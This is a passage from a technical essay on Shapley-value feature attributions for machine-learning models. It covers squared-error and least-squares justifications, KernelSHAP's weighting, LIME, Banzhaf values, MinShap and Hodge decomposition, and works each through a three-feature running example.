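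Requiring the scores to sum to 21 would not change the answer. The total expected squared error over the three features is 96 at (10, 7, 4) and larger everywhere else, and these scores already sum to 21.

### Absolute error and other losses

Other measures of error lead to other scores:

| What the score minimises | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error (mean) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
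| Expected absolute error (median) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Largest possible error (midpoint of the range) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 27 |

Feature 3 adds nothing in four of the six orders, so its median contribution is 0. A score of 0 has an expected absolute error of 4, compared with 5⅓ for the Shapley value. The medians add up to only 9 because each feature completes the interaction in just a third of the orders, so no median includes any of the interaction's value.

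Requiring the scores to sum to 21 doesn't single out the Shapley values under absolute error. The analyst must add 12 units to the medians to reach 21, and each unit raises the total absolute error by 1/3 whichever feature receives it. Giving all 12 to feature 1 is therefore as good as giving 4 to each feature. Squared error favours the even split because it penalises large errors heavily, with one error of 8 counting as much as four errors of 4.

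Medians also break the linearity axiom. Suppose one model outputs 12 when all three features are present, and another outputs 12 when at least one is present. In each model, every feature adds 12 in a third of the orders, so all the medians are 0. In the sum of the two models, a feature adds 12 whenever it joins first or last, so all the medians are 12.

Overstating a score may also be less harmful than understating it. An auditor looking for influential features, for example, may worry more about missing one than about a false alarm. If each unit of understatement does more than twice as much harm as a unit of overstatement, and harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, the best score for feature 3 jumps from 0 to 12.

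The choice of loss matters, although squared error isn't the only loss that leads to the mean. Preferring squared error because it makes the scores add up relies on the efficiency axiom again. An independent defence would have to show that large errors deserve extra weight, and it is hard to see why they should when the aim is to explain a prediction.

### What the score is in error about

When a model receives all its inputs at once, no event shows that the true contribution of feature 3 was 0 or 12. By contrast, if someone guesses the height of the next person to enter a room, we can see how wrong the guess was when that person arrives.

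This is the main objection to the argument. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) treats the dependence on order as arbitrary and presents the Shapley value as a way to remove it by averaging over all orders. Averaging treats the orders alike, but that doesn't make the result an estimate of a true contribution. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging every possible contrast is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts much more relevant than others. If the relevant question is what happens when one feature returns to its baseline while the rest stay as they are, the true answers are 18, 15 and 12, and each Shapley value is 8 too low.

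In game theory, the error can be the difference between a player's actual payoff and their Shapley value. Kargin (2018), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, draws on bargaining models in which chance decides who makes the first offer, and that player gets a larger share. The variance of D measures how far the payoff tends to be from the value.

A defender can reply that the score is a prediction of what a feature will add in an unknown context, meaning the set of other features present. Suppose an online form has three optional fields, and the model enters zero for any field left blank. An applicant whose answers would all be 1 fills in field 3. The output rises by 12 if the other two fields are already complete and doesn't change otherwise, so a score for feature 3 is a prediction that can turn out wrong.

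The reply gives the error a meaning, but it also makes the distribution depend on which fields applicants actually complete. If they complete each of the other fields independently with probability 0.9, both are complete 81 per cent of the time, and the best score for feature 3 is 9.72. The same calculation gives 15.72 for feature 1 and 12.72 for feature 2, so the scores add up to 38.16 instead of 21. Feature 3's Shapley value of 4 is the best prediction for someone who considers every completion rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

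When a model always receives every input, the score summarises experiments that someone could run on the model. The results are facts about the model, and their mean is a reasonable summary. But there is no further "true contribution" for the mean to approximate, so a small squared error only shows that the results are similar.

### Reporting the spread with the mean

The variance of D shows how much a single number leaves out. Kargin proposes reporting it alongside the value, much as an investor considers a stock's risk as well as its expected return. In one of his games, three players all have a value of 20, but their variances are 299, 230 and 155. Player 1 adds 0 when joining first and 42 when joining last, while player 3 adds 6 and 36. Someone averse to strategic risk, in Roth's sense, would prefer to be player 3.

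The spread of a player's contributions can be much larger than the player's score. In a voting game where any majority of n players is worth n, each player has a score of 1. A player adds n in one of the n possible positions in the order and nothing in the others, so the variance is n − 1 (Kargin gives it as n). With 101 players, the score is still 1, but the standard deviation is 10.

This spread is not statistical uncertainty, though it is easy to mistake for it. In Kargin's example from epidemiology, four risk factors share responsibility for 77 per cent of heart attacks. Smoking has a score of 0.211 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and VLDL, a type of cholesterol, has a score of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.056. Kargin applies a standard significance test, as if these standard deviations measured statistical uncertainty, and concludes that smoking has a significant effect and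 VLDL does not.

That significance test doesn't fit the purpose, because it checks whether an estimate could differ from zero by chance in a small sample, and the spread over orders would remain even with data on the whole population. Feature 3 in the running example would fail the test too, with a score of 4 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, although it adds 12 whenever the other two features are present. Writing its score as 4 ± 5.7 would also suggest that it sometimes lowers the output, which it never does.

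Reporting a feature's average contribution for each position in the order can be more informative than reporting a standard deviation. For feature 3 these averages are 0, 0 and 12, and no error remains. For player 1 in Kargin's game they are 0, 18 and 42, and the squared error falls from 299 to 3. Most of the error in these two games therefore comes from reporting only one number per feature. With many features, however, the averages make a long table.

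### Random baselines

The baseline can vary as well as the order of the features. The marginal scores are means of the scores for fixed baselines, which Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* from the linearity of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi call these means Random Baseline Shapley. The conditional scores cannot be written as such means, because the conditional value function draws the absent features from a different distribution for each coalition.

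The running example with feature 3 as a copy of feature 1 has four equally likely baselines:

| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Features 1 and 2 have the same mean contribution, but they matter against different baselines. The identity from the start of this section still holds if D is a feature's contribution in a random order against a random baseline, so each feature's mean is the score with the smallest expected squared error.

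The variance now has two parts. For feature 3 it is 23.75, of which 6.75 comes from differences between the baseline scores and 17 from differences between orders for a given baseline. If an analyst averages over baselines first, as the marginal value function does, and then measures the spread over orders, the variance is only 7.25 because the averaging has already removed most of the variation.

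*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) uses a similar construction to assign values to the people who supply training data. Each random draw of their datasets creates a fixed game with its own Shapley values, and the paper defines the expectation and variance of those values over the draws.

Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of day had a mean score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative scores almost cancelled out. But against more than 60 per cent of the baselines, the hour had the largest absolute score of the five features.

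Sampling more baselines makes the estimate of the mean more precise but does not reduce this spread, so the mean describes the individual scores no better. With 100 baselines, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hour's mean score ran from −36 to 15, which implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals between baselines. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the scores and checking their variance and interquartile range before relying on the mean.

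They also tried grouping the baselines by the scores they produce and reporting a mean for each group. One model estimated the chance that a person earns more than $50,000, and gave a low estimate for someone with a lot of education. Education had a mean score of −0.01 overall, but its mean was 0.08 in a group with 28 per cent of the baselines and −0.15 in another with 10 per cent. Capital gains had an overall mean of −0.03, nearly all of it from a group with 4.4 per cent of the baselines, where the mean was −0.70.

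These groups show patterns that are not visible in the overall mean. The method forms the groups by putting similar scores together, so their small internal spread is not independent evidence that the patterns are real.

The distribution over baselines is an assumption, like the distribution over orders, but a user's question can help to choose it. Merrick and Taly examined a rejected loan application to which their model gave a default risk of 0.28. With all applications as baselines, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. With only accepted applications as baselines, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is more useful to someone who asks why this application was rejected when others were accepted.

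### The minimum instead of the mean

For some purposes, no kind of average is suitable. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) want to select the features that provide information about an outcome that the other features do not. They use a global game in which a feature's contribution is the reduction in squared prediction error, and they score each feature by its minimum contribution over orders instead of its mean.

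In the example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with random noise of variance 1 added at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 do not improve the prediction of the outcome.

| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
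| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values are all positive because X1 and X2 help when X3 is absent. The minimum is positive only for X3, the only feature that can't be replaced. The minima add up to 1 rather than 3, which doesn't matter because the aim is to select features rather than divide a total.

The method requires that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also add nothing to any larger one, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. Feature 3 in the running example violates it, since it adds nothing to {1} but 12 to {1, 2}. The condition can also fail when the game measures prediction error. Suppose the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, so both have a minimum of 0 and MinShap discards them, although together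 they determine the outcome.

When the condition holds and the contributions are known exactly, a feature's minimum is zero if and only if it adds nothing when it joins last. A single test, removing the feature from the full set and retraining, would then show whether the minimum is zero. But MinShap may be more reliable than this test when the contributions are estimates. In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, it selected features more accurately than the test, which tended to keep too many.

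On California house-price data, MinShap with a random forest kept only three of the eight features: latitude, longitude and median income. The squared prediction error with these three was 0.346, compared with 0.320 with the seven features that the removal test kept, so the discarded features still held some useful information. With XGBoost, another type of model, the difference was less than 1 per cent.

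Drawing more orders makes an estimated mean more precise, but it can only lower a minimum. In simulations with 1,000 cases, using more orders made MinShap miss more relevant features. Zheng and Raskutti therefore offer a less strict rule for small samples, which keeps a feature if there is evidence that it contributes in enough of the orders, even if not in all.

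## The additive approximation with the smallest weighted squared error

The Shapley values also solve a fitting problem defined without marginal contributions. Each feature gets a score, and the predicted output of a coalition is the sum of its members' scores. The attribution error is now the difference between this prediction and the coalition's actual output. Among all scores that add up to the output for the full set, the Shapley values minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, if each coalition's error has the right weight.

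### The fitting problem

Suppose that v(empty set) = 0. If it isn't, subtract it from every coalition's value, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. Let x_i be the score of feature i, x(S) the sum of the scores in coalition S, and w_s the weight on each coalition of size s. The problem is to

minimise Σ w_s · [v(S) − x(S)]², subject to x(N) = v(N),

where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty set and N, since the error at those two is zero anyway.

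This is a regression on a dataset with one row for each coalition. The predictors are n columns of zeros and ones that record which features are present, and the outcome is v(S). The regression does not use the true outcomes that the model was trained to predict.

With three features, the weights that lead to the Shapley values are all equal, so the running example can use an unweighted sum of squared errors. The table gives the error v(S) − x(S) for three sets of scores that each add up to 21: the Shapley values, an equal split, and the marginal contributions when the features are added in the order 1, 2, 3.

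| Coalition S | v(S) | Error with 10, 7, 4 | Error with 7, 7, 7 | Error with 6, 3, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| {2} | 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | −4 | −7 | −12 |
| {1, 2} | 9 | −8 | −5 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 6 | −8 | −8 | −12 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | −8 | −11 | −12 |
| Sum of errors | | −36 | −36 | −36 |
| Sum of squares | | 240 | 276 | 432 |

The Shapley values have the smallest squared error, but much of each total is the same for all three sets of scores. The errors sum to −36 in every column because each feature belongs to three of the six coalitions, so moving a unit of score from one feature to another doesn't change the sum. The average error is therefore always −6, which contributes 216 to each total. The scores can only affect the rest, which is 24 for the Shapley values, 60 for the equal split and 216 for the single order.

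All three sets of scores have the same total absolute error, 36. The single-order scores predict three of the six coalitions exactly, but they have the largest squared error because three errors of 12 have a larger sum of squares than six smaller errors with the same total.

### Solving it with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is an extra unknown, λ, that lets us handle the constraint by adding it to the quantity we minimise:

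½ · Σ w_s · [v(S) − x(S)]² + λ · [x(N) − v(N)].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each x_i is zero, which gives one equation per feature:

Σ w_s · [v(S) − x(S)] = λ, summed over the coalitions S that contain i (other than N).

The weighted errors of the coalitions containing a feature must therefore add up to the same total for every feature. In the running example, the Shapley values give a total of −20 for all three features. The equal split gives −14 for feature 1 and −26 for feature 3, so moving some score from feature 3 to feature 1 reduces the squared error.

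Game theorists call v(S) − x(S) the excess of S and interpret it as the coalition's dissatisfaction with a proposed division. In *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues add up the weighted excesses of each player's coalitions and minimize the largest of these sums. This gives the same scores as minimizing the weighted squared error, because the sums have a fixed total and their maximum is smallest when they are all equal. Features can't be dissatisfied, so in model explanation the excess can only be interpreted as an approximation error.

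To solve the equations, subtract the one for feature j from the one for feature i. Coalitions that contain both features cancel. The others come in pairs T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature, and the predictions for the two members of a pair differ by exactly x_i − x_j. Let t be the size of T, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is

α · (x_i − x_j) = Σ w_(t+1) · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})], summed over all T,

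where α = Σ C(n − 2, s − 1) · w_s, summed over the sizes s from 1 to n − 1.

If α is positive, this fixes the difference between any two scores, and the constraint x(N) = v(N) fixes their sum, so there is exactly one solution.

Faigle and Grabisch give an identity that confirms that the solution is a minimum. It also gives the cost of using any other scores y that satisfy the constraint:

error of y = smallest error + α · Σ (y_i − x_i)².

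In the running example, α is 2. The equal split differs from the Shapley values by −3, 0 and 3, which adds 2·18 = 36 to the minimum squared error of 240. The single-order scores differ by −4, −4 and 8, which adds 2·96 = 192. Ranking efficient scores by squared error is therefore the same as ranking them by their distance from the Shapley values.

### The weights that give the Shapley values

The Shapley formula gives a similar expression for the difference between two scores. The value v(T ∪ {i}) enters φ_i with the weight t!(n − t − 1)!/n!, because i can join T. It enters φ_j with the weight −(t + 1)!(n − t − 2)!/n!, because j can join T ∪ {i}. Subtracting the second from the first gives t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, and v(T ∪ {j}) has the same weight with the opposite sign. Therefore

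φ_i − φ_j = Σ [t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})].

This matches the solution of the fitting problem if

w_s = (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!,

since w_(t+1) is then t!(n − t − 2)!. Each of the n − 1 terms in α equals (n − 2)!, so α is (n − 1)!, as required. The fitted scores and the Shapley values have the same differences and the same sum, so they are equal. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing.

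The factorials in w_s give every coalition size the same total influence on the comparison between two features i and j. Only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features affect this comparison. There are C(n − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s that contain i but not j, and w_s is proportional to 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), so the total weight of these coalitions is the same for every s.

The same fact gives a formula without factorials. For each size s from 1 to n − 1, take the average output of the coalitions of that size that contain feature i and subtract the average output of those that don't. Add these differences to v(N) and divide by n. For feature 3 in the running example, the difference is 0 − 4.5 at size 1 and 4.5 − 9 at size 2, so its score is (21 − 4.5 − 4.5)/3 = 4.

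Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) derive an equivalent solution in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* and conclude that the regression is essentially another way of averaging coalition values. In practice, it is useful for estimating the scores from a sample of coalitions, but it has no benefit when all 2^n values are already available.

Faigle and Grabisch mistakenly print the Shapley weight as C(n − 2, s − 1) instead of its reciprocal. The mistake has no effect in the running example because both coefficients are 1 when n is 3. With four features, the printed weights for sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 1, but the correct ones are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores, the correct weights give scores of 10, 7, 4 and 0, while the printed ones give 9.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5.

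### Who solved it first

The result is older than its use in machine learning. According to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, M. Keane defined and solved a weighted least-squares problem of this kind in 1968. In 1988, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published a solution for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size. Faigle and Grabisch credit them with showing that the Shapley value is a special case.

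Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, allowed some weights to be zero and studied the solutions as a family. They minimised a weighted variance, measuring each excess from the average excess. When the weights depend only on coalition size, this has the same solution as minimising the weighted sum of squared excesses. The average excess and the weighted sum of the excesses are then the same for all scores that add up to v(N), so subtracting the average changes the sum of squares only by a constant.

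Lundberg and Lee reached the result by starting from regression, and they mention in a footnote that they came across the 1988 formulation while preparing their paper.

### Lundberg and Lee's kernel

In their version, the weight on a coalition of size s is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

which they call the Shapley kernel. Since C(n, s) = n!/[s!(n − s)!], the kernel equals

[(n − 1)/n!] · (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!.

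The factor in front is the same for every coalition, so this is the weighting derived above. For three features the kernel is 1/3 at both sizes. For four features it varies:

| Size s | Number of coalitions | (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)! | Kernel | Total kernel weight of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The kernel is symmetric in coalition size and lowest for middle-sized coalitions. Their weight relative to that of very small or very large coalitions falls quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

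The weights in the Shapley formula have a similar shape to the kernel, but they apply to what one feature adds to a coalition, whereas the kernel applies to the coalition's whole output. For four features, the formula gives weights of 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 to coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 other features. Using these weights in the regression would give the wrong scores.

Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would make a regression return the Shapley values, and the theorem shows that such weights exist. It gives no separate reason to weight a coalition of one feature 70 times as heavily as a coalition of five, and an analyst who had never heard of the Shapley value would probably not have chosen these weights.

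### The infinite weights at the two ends

The kernel's formula divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full set, and Lundberg and Lee treat the weight of each as infinite. Any error on either one would make the total weighted error infinite, so the best approximation must match both outputs exactly. Its constant term is therefore v(empty set), and its scores add up to v(N) − v(empty set), as the efficiency axiom requires.

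A computer can't work with infinite weights, so Lundberg and Lee use the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns. In the running example, the constant is 0 and x_3 is 21 − x_1 − x_2, which leaves an ordinary regression with two unknown scores and six coalitions.

We can also see what happens with large but finite weights. Give each of the six middle coalitions a weight of 1, put the same weight on both ends, and let the regression choose the constant:

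| Weight at each end | Constant | Scores | Fitted output for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 9, 6, 3 | 15 |
| 10 | −1.19 | 9.87, 6.87, 3.87 | 19.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 9.99, 6.99, 3.99 | 20.81 |
| Infinite | 0 | 10, 7, 4 | 21 |

With equal weights on all eight coalitions, the scores are the Banzhaf values. As the weights on the empty coalition and N grow, the scores approach the Shapley values and the fitted output for N approaches 21.

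Lundberg and Lee's proof relies on this limit. Van Batenburg points out that they assume, without proof, that the limit of the best scores is the best set of scores for the limiting problem, which is not always true. Van Batenburg proves the theorem without the limit, by eliminating the constraints first and then solving the remaining regression.

Without the constraint at N, and with the constant still fixed at 0, the best scores in the running example would be 6, 3 and 0. These predict all six middle coalitions exactly, because the interaction appears only when all three features are present. The constraint adds another 12 units to the total of the scores, which raises the squared error from 0 to 240. The regression splits the 12 units equally because that adds the least error. Someone who doesn't need the scores to add up to 21 could fairly call 6, 3 and 0 the better approximation, as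 long as they also report the interaction.

### The kernel as a sampling distribution

Dividing the kernel by its total over all the middle coalitions turns the weights into probabilities. With four features, the total is 2¾, so each coalition of one or three features has a probability of 1/11 and each pair has a probability of 1/22. If Z is a coalition drawn with these probabilities, the problem becomes:

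minimise E[(v(Z) − x(Z))²], subject to x(N) = v(N).

Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change the solution. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) scale the weights into probabilities, so a program can draw coalitions at random and fit the scores to only those. The empty and full coalitions have probability zero because the constraints already fix the approximation's values there.

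In the running example, the six middle coalitions are equally likely. The expected squared error is 40 for the Shapley values, 46 for the equal split and 72 for the single-order scores. A squared error of 40 means a typical miss of about 6.3, on outputs that range from 0 to 21.

This expected error is over the output of a random coalition that is never empty, and each draw is used to measure the error of all the scores together. In the previous section, each feature's Shapley value had an expected squared error of 32 over that feature's random marginal contribution, and the set of features ahead of it was often empty. The separate scores there added up to 21 without any constraint, but these scores need one to do so.

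The size of the error also depends on the value function, but an analyst can't use it to choose a value function. When feature 3 is a copy of feature 1, the marginal and conditional scores both leave a squared error of 42, or 7 per coalition, after we subtract the average output from each coalition value. A smaller error for one value function would only show that its game was closer to additive.

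### The link to LIME

LIME fits the same kind of additive approximation. Covert and colleagues write its objective as

minimise Σ π(S) · [b_0 + (sum of b_i over the features in S) − v(S)]² + Ω(b_1, …, b_n),

where π(S) is the weight on coalition S, b_0 is a constant and the other b's are the scores. Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. It is often proportional to the sum of the scores' absolute values, which pushes small scores to exactly zero and leaves the user with a shorter list.

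Lundberg and Lee obtain the Shapley values from this objective by removing the penalty and using their kernel for π, including its infinite weights on the empty and full feature sets. They call this method Kernel SHAP. They also show that with LIME's heuristic choices, the scores are generally not the Shapley values and can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

The running example shows how local accuracy can fail. LIME gives more weight to inputs that resemble the case it explains. A simple weighting of this kind, though not LIME's default, gives the full set a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each absent feature. With this weighting and no penalty, the best scores are 11⅓, 8⅓ and 5⅓, and the constant is about −7.1. These add up to a prediction of about 17.9, but the model's output is 21.

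All three scores are higher than the Shapley values because this fit gives the most weight to nearly complete coalitions, as a local approximation should, and in those coalitions removing one more feature destroys the interaction. The Shapley kernel is not local in this way, since it gives a coalition with one feature present the same weight as one with a single feature absent. LIME's failure to return the Shapley values is therefore a fault only for users who need the scores to account for the whole prediction, or who want those values for some other reason.

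The two methods can also differ in the game they explain. According to Covert and colleagues, LIME for tabular data replaces an absent categorical feature with a random value other than its own. They object that the feature isn't really absent, because its replacement still depends on its original value. If each feature in the running example can only be 0 or 1, an absent 1 always becomes 0, so LIME's coalition values are those of the zero baseline. Using the Shapley kernel in LIME would then give 10, 7 and 4 rather than the marginal scores.

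## How far the squared-error results single out the Shapley value

A regression weighted by the Shapley kernel returns the Shapley values, but other weights give other scores. The result therefore supports the Shapley value only if there is a reason to choose the Shapley kernel's weights and to require an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions.

### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

In the running example, the regression returned the Banzhaf values when all eight coalitions had the same weight and the constant was free. Hammer and Holzman proved in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992) that this happens in every game.

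The proof uses only averages. The errors of the best fit must average zero over all coalitions, because otherwise a different constant would reduce the squared error. They must also average zero over the coalitions that contain feature i, because otherwise a different score for i would reduce it. So they also average zero over the coalitions without i. The difference between the average output with feature i and the average output without it is therefore the same in the model and the fit. In the fit, this difference is i's score, since the other features are present equally often in both groups. In the model, it is the plain average of i's marginal contributions, which is the Banzhaf value. For feature 3 in the running example, the average output is 7.5 with the feature and 4.5 without it, so its score is 3.

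Hammer and Holzman also give a formula for each term. A product of k features adds 1/2^(k−1) to each of their scores and −(k−1)/2^k to the constant. The term 12·x1·x2·x3 therefore adds 3 to every score and −3 to the constant. The table compares this fit with the Shapley values, using equal weights on all eight coalitions.

| Scores | Constant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3 (Banzhaf) | −3 | 72 |
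| 10, 7, 4 (Shapley) | −4.5, the best for these scores | 78 |
| 10, 7, 4 (Shapley) | 0 | 240 |

With a constant of 0, the Shapley values give a squared error 168 higher than the best fit does. The scores themselves account for only 6 of this, and the other 162 comes from requiring an exact match at the empty coalition and the full set. Someone who wants to explain the number 21 may well accept a larger squared error to match it exactly, but their reason is then the efficiency axiom, not the quality of the fit.

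Hammer and Holzman present their theorem as a "new justification" for using the Banzhaf index of voting power instead of competing indices. A least-squares argument therefore supports an alternative to the Shapley value just as directly, and with simpler weights.

Hammer and Holzman also keep the equal weights but require an exact fit at both ends. The best scores are then the Banzhaf values plus the same amount for every feature. In the running example this amount is 1, which gives the Shapley values of 10, 7 and 4, but only because the Shapley kernel also has equal weights when there are three features. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores, the best scores are 9.75, 6.75, 3.75 and 0.75. Their squared error is 477, compared with 480 for the Shapley values of 10, 7, 4 and 0. They fit slightly better but give credit to a feature that does nothing, which Hammer and Holzman call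 "a serious drawback".

A much better fit can have a similar drawback. Adding products of two features to the approximation reduces the squared error in the original three-feature example from 72 to 18. But the coefficient of feature 3 by itself is then −3, so the fitted output falls when feature 3 joins the empty coalition, even though adding feature 3 never lowers the model's output.

### Every linear rule minimises some squared error

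Faigle and Grabisch show that minimising a squared error does little to distinguish a rule. They prove that every linear rule minimises some squared error if it reproduces additive games, meaning that it scores each feature by its own effect when the output is a sum of separate effects. The squared error can include products of the errors on different coalitions as well as weighted squares. They credit Kultti and Salonen with an earlier version for efficient rules.

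For some rules, plain weights are enough. If {1} and {1, 2} have weight 1, the other middle coalitions have weight 0, and the fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, then the best scores in the running example are 6, 3 and 12. These are the marginal contributions in the order 1, 2, 3, and their error is zero. The Shapley values have an error of 4² + 8² = 80 under the same weights.

The general case has a short proof. Let φ be any linear rule that reproduces additive games, let x be a list of proposed scores, and let e(S) = v(S) − x(S) be the error on coalition S. These errors form a game, so φ can score them too. Define the total error as

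Σ φ_i(e)² + Σ [e(S) − (the sum of φ_i(e) over the members of S)]²,

where the first sum runs over features and the second over coalitions. Since φ is linear and reproduces x, φ_i(e) equals φ_i(v) − x_i. The total error is therefore

Σ [φ_i(v) − x_i]² + Σ [v(S) − (the sum of φ_i(v) over the members of S)]².

The second sum doesn't depend on x, and the first is zero only when x_i = φ_i(v) for every feature i. The rule's own scores are therefore the unique minimizer.

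One rule splits the running example's interaction between features 1 and 2 only, which gives scores of 12, 9 and 0. Under the error built from this rule, these scores have a squared error of 288 and the Shapley values have 312. Under the plain sum of squares from the previous section, the rule's scores again have an error of 288, but the Shapley values have 240. Faigle and Grabisch report that Tanino found a suitable error measure for every rule that divides each dividend in fixed proportions.

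This construction builds the answer into the definition of the error, so nobody would use it to argue for a rule. But it shows that a least-squares theorem supports a rule only if there is an independent reason to measure error the way the theorem does. The theorem still excludes some rules, such as medians, which are not linear, and equal shares for all features, which do not reproduce additive games.

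### How the axioms return

A natural restriction is to measure error by a weighted sum of squared errors, with positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and to require the scores to add up to v(N). Every rule that minimizes such an error is linear, symmetric and efficient. The null-player axiom is the only one of Shapley's four axioms that can still fail, so by the uniqueness theorem, the Shapley value is the only one of these rules that satisfies it.

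The running example can't distinguish between these rules. All of them reproduce the terms 6·x1 and 3·x2 and split the product equally, so they all give 10, 7 and 4. Adding an ignored fourth feature again reveals the difference. If w1, w2 and w3 are the weights on coalitions of one, two and three features, the ignored feature's score is

3 − 9·w3 / (w1 + 2·w2 + w3).

Suppose a model has four features and its output depends only on an interaction among three of them. The fourth feature must then score zero, which the squared-error fit gives only if w1 + 2·w2 = 2·w3, where w1, w2 and w3 are the weights on sets of one, two and three features. If the interaction is between just two features, the other two must score zero, which requires w1 = w3. Together, these conditions put the weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, which is the Shapley kernel for four features.

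Each part of the regression therefore makes the rule satisfy one of the axioms. Squaring the errors makes the rule linear, weighting by size alone makes it symmetric, the constraint makes it efficient, and the particular weights give features the model ignores a score of zero. Anyone who doubts an axiom has the same reason to doubt the corresponding part of the regression.

### A separate fit for each feature

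In *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, Stern and Tettenhorst (2017) obtain the Shapley values by fitting the changes between coalitions instead of the coalitions' outputs. Their fit uses equal weights and no constraint on the total.

The eight coalitions of three features form the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. The cube has 12 edges, four for each feature, and each edge represents the marginal contribution of the feature added along it. With more than three features, the figure is a hypercube.

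For each feature i, Stern and Tettenhorst look for a component game v_i, which assigns feature i a part of every coalition's output. Ideally, v_i would rise by i's marginal contribution whenever i joins a coalition and stay the same whenever another feature joins. Such a game exists only if i adds the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, they choose the game with v_i(empty set) = 0 that minimises the sum of squared errors over all edges, which are pairs of coalitions that differ by one feature. They prove that the component games add up to v at every coalition, and that v_i(N) is the Shapley value of feature i.

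The smallest interesting case is a two-player game with value 1 for the pair and 0 for either player alone. Player 1's component game assigns 1/4 to {1}, −1/4 to {2} and 1/2 to {1, 2}.

| Edge | Target for player 1 | Change in the component game | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty to {1} | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| {1} to {1, 2} | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| empty to {2} | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| {2} to {1, 2} | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

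No game can match all the targets, because they add up to 0 along the route through {1} and to 1 along the route through {2}, and a game has only one value at {1, 2}. The best fit sets that value halfway between, at 1/2, and spreads the difference of 1 equally over the four edges. Each edge is then off by 1/4, so the total squared error is 4·(1/4)² = 1/4. Player 2's component game is the same with the players swapped, so the two games add up to 0 at {1}, 0 at {2} and 1 at {1, 2}, matching the original game.

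Efficiency holds because the component games add up to v. On each edge, the targets for all features sum to the marginal contribution under v, so v fits the summed targets without error. Least-squares solutions add up in the same way as their targets, so the component games must sum to v. A feature that never changes the output has a target of zero on every edge, so its component game is zero too.

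The factorials in the Shapley formula come from counting edges. By symmetry, a unit of marginal contribution on any edge that starts from a coalition of size s has the same effect on the value at N. In a game worth 1 for coalitions with more than s members and 0 for the rest, the only nonzero marginal contributions are on the edges from size s to size s + 1. There are n!/[s!(n − s − 1)!] of these edges, and their effects add to 1, so each has an effect of s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

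This is a better argument than the regression with the Shapley kernel, since nobody has to choose weights of 2 : 1 : 2 or force the scores to add up. But its targets credit each marginal contribution entirely to the feature that joins, which is still a substantive assumption. *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2023) allows other targets but gives up the null-player axiom. For example, if a joining feature shares its contribution equally with the features already present, the same fit for the model 6·x1 with two features gives 4.5 to feature 1 and 1.5 to feature 2, even though the model ignores feature 2.

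### What the component games contain

The Shapley value is only one number in each component game. Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, calculates the component games for an output that appears only when three players are all present. Multiplying these by 12 and adding the separate effects of features 1 and 2 gives the component games for the running example:

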